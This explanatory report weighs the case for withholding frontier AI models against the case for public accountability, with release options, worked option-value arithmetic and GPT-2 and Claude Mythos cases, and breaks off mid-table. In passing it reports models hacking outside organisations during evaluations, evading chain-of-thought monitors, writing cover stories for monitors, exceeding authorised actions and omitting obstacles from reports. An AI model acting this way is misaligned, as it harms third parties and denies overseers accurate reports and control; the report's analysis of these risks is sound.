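# Withholding powerful AI models: the case for caution and the case for public accountability

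## What it means to withhold a model

Withholding an AI model means keeping a finished model from general use, either inside the company that built it or among a few partners. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in late November 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both had models far stronger than anything they sold. Mills, who drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, also reported that staff at both companies were debating whether the public should ever get these models. Some people believe that releasing such a system before anyone understands it risks irreversible harm. Others believe that secrecy gives a few corporations power over economies and elections and frees them from outside checks.

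This report concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A developer trains a model by running a program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold what the model has learned and are stored in a file. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or train it further. Most customers use the model without having the file, by sending requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor their requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

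Withholding models is a fairly new practice. AI developed as an academic field in which researchers expected one another to put their code and models online with their papers. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane writes that these systems travelled with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because everyone treated them as scientific knowledge rather than hazardous machines. Shevlane borrows the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's idea of a knowledge-control regime, a set of legal or informal rules that allocates rights, duties and restrictions over knowledge. Patents and military classification are both examples. A company that withholds a model creates its own regime and mostly writes the rules itself.

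OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and a year later offered its successor, GPT-3, only through an interface. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halt among the year's safety incidents. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model.

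### The steps between secrecy and openness

A developer that could build a frontier model has at least six options, which run from the most closed to the most open.

| Step | Who can use the model | Who can study it | Can the developer reverse the step? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not training | Nobody | Nobody; researchers can only extrapolate from earlier models | Yes, by starting later |
| Training without using | Nobody, apart from testers | The developer's test staff and any evaluators it admits | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
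| Internal deployment | The developer's staff, including those building the next model | Staff and any evaluators the developer admits | Partly: it can shut the model down but keeps whatever the model helped to build |
| Restricted access | Outside organisations that the developer or a government chooses | Those organisations, within agreed terms | Mostly: it can end access, but partners keep their results |
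| General access with safeguards | Any customer | Any customer, by sending requests and examining the answers | Mostly: it can withdraw the service but not undo what customers did with it |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, including the model's internals | No |

A developer cannot entirely avoid using a model it trains, because it has to run the model to find out what it can do. This testing carries its own risks. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and concluded that Claude had hacked three outside organisations during those runs.

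A company can allow internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, for some kinds of work and delay it for others. In November, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Work on security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The rule is a response to concerns about recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

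With both restricted and general access, the weights stay on the developer's machines. The two differ in who gets an account and in how far the developer relies on safeguards (refusals, filters and account checks) instead of on knowing its customers. A developer that publishes the weights loses that control altogether. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report on how to govern such releases, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that people can copy published weights indefinitely and remove the built-in safeguards with a little more training, at minimal cost.

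Outside study generally gets easier further down the table, while reversal gets harder. But a developer can let outside evaluators examine a model closely, including its internals, without making it available to any customer. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who have access much like an employee's. A large part of the dispute is how much of the scrutiny that release allows could come from such arrangements instead. If outsiders could study a model only through its release, every gain in scrutiny would mean some loss of control.

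Press coverage of Anthropic's announcement blurred two separate measures. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first phase of training, from November to January, and it put off the general release of some finished frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse reach a higher standard. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described the first measure as a pause in release, although an untrained model cannot yet be released. CNN's report, which appeared as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, omitted the word "some" when it described the second as a pause on new advanced models. Business Today's narrower wording is probably better, since CNN also noted that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months. Only the second measure is withholding in the strict sense. The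 first also matters, because a developer gains no private advantage from a model that does not exist, while it may gain one from a model it withholds.

### Weights, use and information

A company can withhold a model's weights, access to the model, or information about it, and it can release one of these while withholding another.

Anthropic did not make Claude Mythos Preview available to the general public, but it did publish a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. By contrast, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing the model's size or how it had built the training data. Open weights can also come with very little information. Özcan and colleagues note that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch. They also note that Meta released the weights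 of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

A company can disclose or withhold several kinds of information about a model, including whether it exists, what it scored in tests, how well its safeguards held, how it was trained, and what employees use it for. Some of this could help an attacker or a competitor, but much of it could not. The danger of a model is no reason to hide, for example, the number of times it broke out of a test environment. Asawa and Gonzalez make a related point about nuclear weapons in their essay *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026). Society would not have gained from publishing every detail needed to build one, but independent scientists understood the underlying physics well enough to warn about the consequences and push back on government policy. They grant that the analogy is loose, but think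 the situation with AI is already worse in this respect, because fewer and fewer people outside the companies know how the most capable systems work.

The November reports also mention the model's products, which are distinct from its weights, its use, and information about it. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematicians can check such a proof line by line without access to the model. They learn from it that the model is strong at mathematics, but learn almost nothing about whether it is safe.

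### What public accountability requires

People who object to secret models often ask for transparency, but accountability is a more demanding thing. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave an influential definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being whatever person or body the actor has to answer to. The relationship has four parts:

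- information: the actor must explain and justify what it did;
- questioning: the forum can ask for more, and challenge the explanation;
- judgment: the forum can approve or condemn the conduct;
- consequences: the actor may suffer something if the judgment goes against it.

Accountability is public, in the sense used here, when the forum does this on the public's behalf.

Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability, not a form of it, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would provide information without such scrutiny. The company promised to publish figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and suggested using perplexity to limit how capable models may become. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*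 reports the objections that the proposal names nobody to verify compliance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore the limits, and that outsiders cannot check the figures because OpenAI calculates them with its own internal code.

Outside evaluation can reveal more, since an evaluator can at least ask questions. But Asawa and Gonzalez observe that the companies still decide who gets access, when, to what, and how much of the result the public sees. Shevlane borrows a distinction between rights and privileges from the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld. If one party has a right to something, another has a duty to provide it, whereas a privilege is only the freedom to act, which nobody else is entitled to prevent. A company that invites evaluators voluntarily exercises a privilege, and it can stop inviting them.

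People can also judge a company without having any power over it. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a campaigning and research group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Neither group could force the company to answer. Shareholders have power over a listed company, but they use it on their own behalf.

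Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a proposal that would supply all four parts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. According to Business Today, he also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of a model that fails safety requirements. It was only a proposal when he published it, and the steps Anthropic had taken towards it by then were voluntary.

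### The two arguments

Both sides argue in part from facts that evidence could settle and in part from values that it could not. The case for caution, in its strongest form:

- C1 (empirical). Releasing some frontier models adds seriously to what people can already do with existing models and tools (this addition is the marginal risk). People may use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the models may act outside their instructions.
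- C2 (empirical). When training ends, the developer does not yet know all that the model can do, or how well the safeguards will hold.
- C3 (empirical). Later withdrawal does not repair some of the harm. Nobody can recall open weights, and closing an account does not reverse an attack.
- C4 (empirical). Withholding reduces the expected harm. The model is less dangerous inside the company than outside it, and somebody makes good use of the lead time, the period before someone else has or releases a model with the same dangerous capability.
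- C5 (empirical). Withholding mostly costs time, and society can make up the loss later.
- C6 (value). If one choice risks irreversible harm and the other mostly costs time, the decision-maker should accept the delay.
- Conclusion: a developer should withhold a frontier model until it has good evidence that releasing it is safe.

C4 is especially important here. Amodei himself writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which suggests the lead time is usually short. An Anthropic spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". On C1, Özcan and colleagues conceded in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety while capabilities were rising so fast.

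The case for public accountability:

- P1 (empirical). A company that alone can use the best model gains an advantage over competitors, customers and governments. The advantage grows with the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the best model the company uses itself and the best one the public can use.
- P2 (empirical). Some of the advantage lasts, because the company can use the model to build the next one and to strengthen its position in markets and politics.
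- P3 (empirical). Without access, outsiders cannot test what the company says about the model, including the claim that it is too dangerous to release.
- P4 (empirical). Commercial interest influences what the company decides and what it discloses.
- P5 (empirical). No outside body has both the information and the legal power to correct the company.
- P6 (value). Nobody should hold power on this scale without answering to a body that acts for the public.
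- Conclusion: a company should not withhold a frontier model on its own authority. It should either release the model or submit to public accountability for keeping it.

P4 does not specify the direction of the bias. Asawa and Gonzalez suspect that safety arguments, even sincere ones, can limit competition, which would bias companies toward withholding too much. The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits first and release models too early. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay, so caution does not always cost a company money, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

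To show that companies should release their models, the accountability argument needs the further empirical premise that release is the only check that works. OpenAI leans somewhat towards this premise in *People must remain in control of the future*, where it argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Asawa and Gonzalez, who take both fears seriously, are not convinced that openness alone would prevent that concentration. They argue that weaker open models would leave the leading companies' power largely intact, and that nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on strong ones. Under general access, the developer still decides who may use the model and on what terms.

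So one can consistently accept both conclusions and want a company to hold a dangerous model back and to answer to an outside body for doing so. The real conflict is between C5 and P2. Advocates of caution assume society can recover what it loses by waiting, while their critics think a company may use the wait to gain a position nobody can take away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named both dangers in September 2026: humans losing control of the future to AI, and power concentrating in one person or company. If P5 is also true, and no adequate outside body exists yet, a company that has just finished training a dangerous model cannot do what both arguments require, because setting up such a body could easily take longer than its few months of lead time.

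## Why a release may be impossible to undo

The case for caution depends on the fact that a developer can release a withheld model later but may be unable to take back one it has released. Tests before release miss some of a model's flaws, and some of the harm those flaws cause after release cannot be undone. The developer should also know more after waiting. On this view, a developer that is unsure should wait, even if its best guess today is that release would do more good than harm.

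There is good evidence that testing is incomplete. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, compares the model with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the developer learns little about how it will behave with customers. Unnamed employees told Axios, whose report the website Freedom Bunker relays, that the most advanced unreleased models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written cover stories for the people monitoring them.

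### The value of waiting

Economists worked out the value of waiting while studying a quite different problem. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when a society should develop a piece of wild land. They took up a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain.

Suppose the expected benefits of building in a valley are slightly greater than those of preserving it. Judging by these averages alone, a planner should build. But in ten years the planner will know much better what the preserved valley is worth, and building now would make it too late to act on that knowledge. A planner who waits can still build if the valley turns out to be worth little. Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation deserves extra credit for this reason, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

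Economists call the extra credit quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision involves uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The chance to learn is just as necessary as irreversibility, which people who argue for withholding models tend to focus on. A company that withholds a model for three months but studies nothing in that time gains no quasi-option value.

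A developer can study a model and also change it, whereas the planner can only find out what the valley is worth. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster, like a throw of dice. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong".

### What a developer can take back

A developer that runs its model as an online service can withdraw it or switch everyone back to an older model, but it cannot take back what customers have already copied, such as working attack code. Customers can also train another model on the withdrawn model's answers, a technique called distillation, so some of its abilities may survive in a competitor's product. OpenAI reported stronger protections against unauthorised distillation when it released GPT-6.2.

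Open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, and licences do not provide one. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but people in China allegedly used them that way anyway. Researchers are working on technical substitutes, all at an early stage, including defensive layers that survive retraining, locks that stop anyone without a key from altering the weights, and "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Even well-meaning users can make an open model less safe, because a small and apparently harmless change can weaken its safety training, and standard tests often do not detect this.

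For these reasons, Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model's weights only after demonstrating that it is safe, with more openness for models with stronger evidence of safety. That evidence could be a safety case, a structured argument that links precise safety claims to test results. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed this approach. For models that exceed a danger threshold but have clear scientific value, the proposal would allow only credentialed researchers to download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Researchers could also use the model in a sandbox without holding the weights. The developer can still withdraw a model from a sandbox, but has less ability to withdraw one that researchers have downloaded, since one careless recipient can leak the file.

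### A worked example

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. All the numbers here are invented.

A developer has finished a model that has a 2% chance (p) of containing a serious flaw, which would cause a loss of 1,000 (D) after release. Three more months (t) of testing would have a 50% chance (q) of finding the flaw if it exists, and the developer could then repair it. Each month of waiting deprives society of benefits worth 2 (b). C stands for all other losses from waiting.

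If the developer releases now, the expected loss from the flaw is pD, or 20. If it waits, the tests remove half of that. The wait therefore saves pqD, or 10, and costs bt, or 6, plus C. Waiting pays if

pqD > bt + C, which here means 10 > 6 + C.

With no other costs, waiting is better by 4. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two measures that are easy to confuse. Quasi-option value, here 10, measures only what learning is worth to someone who preserves the option. A related measure, which the economists Dixit and Pindyck developed for business investment, gives the net value of preserving the option, here 4 minus C. Citing the 10 alone overstates the case for delay.

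Now suppose the developer offers the model only as an online service, and that withdrawing it after trouble starts would recover 60% of the loss, leaving 400 unrecoverable. Waiting then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 400, or 4, but still costs 6, so the developer should release the service at once. It should still test the same model, with the same possible flaw, for three more months before publishing the weights, which is the reasoning behind staged release.

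The argument justifies only a limited delay. If three months of tests find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 2% to about 1%. Three more months of equally good tests would then save about 5 but lose 6, so the developer should stop testing and release the model.

Almost every term is in dispute.

| Term | Why advocates of caution expect waiting to pay | Why their critics expect release to pay |
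| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a serious flaw (p) | Models increasingly recognise tests, so good results may hide a flaw | Most warnings of this kind have not come true |
| Loss (D) | The worst cases could kill very many people | Attackers can already do much of the damage with existing tools |
| Share of the loss that recall recovers | None for open weights, and little once an attack has happened | Most of it, if the developer monitors its service well |
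| Chance that tests find the flaw (q) | Specialists need time more than anything else | Customers find problems that no test team would think of |
| Benefits forgone each month (b) | Society gets them a few months late | Patients and researchers cannot always wait |
| Other costs (C) | Outside oversight can keep them small | They include power that the company may never give up |

People disagree most about p and D. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls such warnings "doomsday narratives". The formula cannot settle this disagreement, and someone who is free to choose D can get any answer. If D were 100,000, waiting would save 1,000, far more than its cost of 6. But the expected loss remaining after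 the tests would also be 1,000, far more than the 2 a month the model earns. A short delay would then make little sense, and the developer should not release the model until it has much better tests.

If tests would catch only one flaw in five (q = 0.2), waiting avoids an expected loss of 4 but costs 6, so it is no longer worthwhile. Yet the model is as dangerous as before. Its expected loss is still 20, and it would have to serve customers for ten months to make up for that. Poor tests therefore weaken the case for waiting without strengthening the case that release is safe, and are mostly a reason to improve the tests.

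Özcan and colleagues note that some developers publish weights partly because they believe public scrutiny exposes safety problems better than internal testing does. If those developers are right, they learn faster by releasing than by waiting, and Arrow and Fisher's reasoning is much weaker here, because the planner in their problem learned nothing extra by building. The usual reply is that a developer can learn much of this from a few hundred outside testers, or from a service it can still withdraw.

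The example also counts losses to society, but in practice a company makes the decision, and most of both D and C would fall on other people. The company's own interest could therefore lead it to release too early or wait too long.

### When several developers can each decide

So far the example has had one developer. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered what happens when several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each person honestly judges whether the action would do good, and the action happens if any one of them goes ahead. The most optimistic person therefore decides for everyone, and that person is more likely than the others to have made a mistake.

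As another invented example, suppose releasing a certain kind of model would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates this value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. A single developer makes the wrong choice about 16% of the time. Even if no developer is reckless or greedy, at least one releases about 58% of the time when five work independently, and about 82% of the time when ten do.

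Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give some weight to what the others would do. They could pool their evidence, take a vote, or each set a higher threshold for acting. In the example, if all five developers required an estimate of at least 0.8, the chance of a wrong release would fall back to roughly that of a single developer. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent. Developers who rely on the same tests miss the same problems, which weakens the curse but also makes their agreement less reassuring.

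The unilateralist's curse also applies to vetoes. If any one of several bodies can block a release, the most pessimistic one decides, and society loses models that would have done good.

Özcan and colleagues describe a case that resembles the curse. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it kept the weights closed. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, which by July 2025 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the benchmarks did not measure the dangerous skills and Anthropic had not disclosed its thresholds.

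Critics conclude that caution fails unless developers coordinate it. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival releases a model with the same flaw during the three-month wait. The harm happens anyway half the time, so the wait saves 5 instead of 10. Society also loses less by waiting, because people get similar benefits from the rival's model, but the cautious company loses customers to the rival. Events in 2026 lend some support to the critics' view. In September the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI backed slower development. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic itself released two models in November.

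The objection is weaker if caution spreads, and Amodei claims that it does. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, replies that Anthropic's own progress also gives competitors a reason to hurry. Both effects are plausible, and stories about recruitment cannot show which is larger.

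### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest recent case of a company stopping a release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for reliably staying within what users had authorised or for describing its own work to them, according to CBS News.

Jain also described a trade-off. OpenAI wants a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, and it calls the tendency to give up "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. But if an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) tries harder to get round obstacles, it may also get round those put there on purpose. If so, extra time won't necessarily fix the flaw, because training against it may bring back the laziness that customers dislike.

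OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In one sense OpenAI did what the waiting argument recommends, because it found a fault, kept its options open and returned with a different model. What the wait achieved is much less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared the same day, and thezvi quotes it as finding that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

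Outsiders cannot see how much a company learned from such a delay, and sometimes they cannot see how long it lasted. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training it delayed by six weeks, or will see the new one. The blog still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk.

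### How much understanding is enough

Advocates of caution often want developers to wait until they understand a model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, tried to turn this into a rule in his essay "Perplexity and Intelligence", which OpenAI published on 22 November.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To score a model, OpenAI takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages this over a long text that the model did not see in training. This average is called log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's internal code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token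 a probability of about 37%. A model that scored 0.76, and that began to solve open problems in mathematics, gave it about 47%.

Pachocki argues that important abilities appeared at particular scores, and that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he admitted OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for monitoring research to keep up. He therefore proposes limits that all developers would agree not to cross "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*. One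 such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

This would directly address the unilateralist's curse, because no developer could go ahead based only on its own optimism. But it would work only if every developer joined, and The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

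Pachocki lists several weaknesses in the measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could respect the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

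Pachocki asks for a milestone in understanding, which is much less than full understanding. Full understanding could mean that researchers can explain every computation inside a model. Nobody can do this for any frontier model, including those that millions of people use every day, so requiring it would rule out every future release and imply that past releases were wrong. Full understanding could also mean a complete list of what the model can do, which is hardly more achievable because users keep finding new ways to combine a model with other tools. thezvi quotes Amodei's remark that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", so a standard that requires zero risk amounts to a ban.

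Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Özcan and colleagues ask whether some future models will be too capable to release openly in any safe form, and acknowledge that keeping such models closed may be the safest course. Advocates of caution who accept that some models may have to stay closed permanently should say so, because defending a permanent restriction takes different arguments from defending a delay.

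A more workable standard is to understand the model well enough for a particular release. The developer would name the harms that matter, give evidence that the model cannot cause them or that safeguards would prevent them, and show that it would notice if its own assessment were wrong. The bar should be highest for open weights, because the developer cannot recall the model after discovering a mistake.

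Even this may take longer than the proposed delays allow. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests a 60-day rule in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The rule delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The result depends on the forecasting model's assumptions, but it seems right that continued research would limit the delay. A fixed waiting period could also end before anyone has learned anything. A milestone of the kind Pachocki suggests would prevent that, but it might never be reached.

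### When delay is irreversible too

Those who favor waiting argue that a release cannot be undone, while delay keeps every option open. Critics reply that any power a company entrenches during the delay may be just as permanent. Their reply is consistent with the economics, since the OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible as well as the benefits at stake.

In the worked example, this loss belongs in C. Suppose there is a 1% chance that three months of exclusive use gives the company a lasting advantage, and that this would mean a loss to society of 500. C is then 5, the total loss from waiting is 11, and the loss it prevents is 10, so the developer should release the model. Both the 1% and the earlier 2% chance of a flaw are invented, and nobody has measured the real probabilities. Anyone who counts unlikely disasters from releasing a model should also count those from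 withholding it.

There is still a case for waiting, because C depends heavily on what the company does in the meantime. A company that restricts a model to testing gains far less from the delay than one whose staff use it every day to build its successor. Outside examiners and a fixed end date could reduce C further, and none of these measures makes the tests less likely to find a flaw.

Coordination is harder to make safe in this way. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects in Freedom Bunker that limits on frontier development would let established companies write the rules and shut newcomers out. He adds that Amodei doesn't explain how to keep the officials in charge of the limits honest. Shared limits would stop the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone, but they would also give the companies already at the frontier a legal way to stay there.

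## Whether delay gives defenders time

Delaying a model's release can help even when the danger is not a flaw that the developer can find and repair. A model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software is working properly, so three more months of testing will not remove the danger, but other people can use that time to repair the software.

In this version of the argument, a developer discovers that a new model has a dangerous ability and at first gives the model only to a limited group of defenders. They look for the weaknesses that an attacker with the same model would find, programmers write a fix for each one, and users install the fixes. The developer then releases the model, with far fewer weaknesses left for attackers to exploit. All this has to happen before a rival releases a model with the same ability.

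Defenders can secure software only as fast as the slowest step allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, programmers can fix 100 a month, and defenders have a six-month lead. At the end of it, 400 flaws remain, whether the model finds all 1,000 on the first day or over three months, because fixing them is the slowest step. Fixing 60% of the flaws may not remove 60% of the danger, since an attacker may need only one.

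The fixes also help only if attackers would have found the same flaws. If software contains far more flaws than anyone will ever find, a rival's model may find a different set, and much of the repair work will have achieved little. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the flaws found by different frontier models overlap.

### What a model adds to existing risk

A delay is only worth its cost if release carries a marginal risk, meaning that the model would give attackers something they lack. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a test for it with six steps:

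1. Identify the threat, including who would carry out the attack and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how easily people can do the same thing without the model.
3. List the defences that already limit it.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

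They wrote the test for open weights, but it works for any kind of release. When they applied it to existing studies of misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, they concluded that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model gives dangerous information but not check whether a web search gives the same.

Delay matters mainly at the fifth step. If defenders can remove the added risk with a few months' work, a developer has a good reason to give them those months. If nobody can fix the weakness, or fixing it would take ten years, a short delay only postpones the harm.

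The marginal-risk test has a weakness, because each release raises the baseline and the next developer can truthfully say that its model adds little. Five developers can pass the test one after another while the total risk grows a great deal. Marginal risk therefore helps predict what one company's decision will change, but it is a poor guide to how much danger society should accept.

### GPT-2 in 2019

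OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early attempt to give defenders time. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It first published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (another name for weights). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

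Other people rebuilt GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said in June that he had trained a copy of the full model, but he decided not to publish it. In August, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own full-size version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI and its academic partners spent part of the delay studying the model. Their final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time. In the report's surveys, people found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next smaller version's. OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

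Anyone could download a full-size copy from August onward, and no wave of misuse followed, which suggests that the delay was not what prevented misuse. More likely, the model added little risk because people could already write spam cheaply by hand. Even that is uncertain, because people who secretly use generated text have no reason to report it.

GPT-2 is also a poor test of whether defenders can use a delay, because they had so little to repair. A detector helps somewhat, but no software update can stop readers from believing false stories. Software security is a much better test, because programmers can permanently fix a known flaw.

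### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has tried using delay to give software defenders time. Its *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

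The choice of partners was also a matter of market power, but it made sense for defence because companies that write widely used software can fix it for all its users.

A test on the Firefox browser gives limited evidence of how much Claude Mythos Preview added to what attackers already had. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that each model got five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in the part of the browser that runs code from websites. Mythos Preview produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced two. However, every attempt started from a flaw someone had already found, and the testers had removed some of the browser's other defences. Anthropic designed and ran the test, and nobody has independently repeated it.

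The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. However, Anthropic acknowledged that models already available to the public could find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. So most of the added risk probably came from Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into attacks rather than from the number of flaws it found.

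### From suspected flaws to fixes

Anthropic's figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects are the best available evidence on whether defenders used the time. Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), counts at each stage the flaws that the model had rated serious (high or critical severity).

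| Stage | Number | Share |
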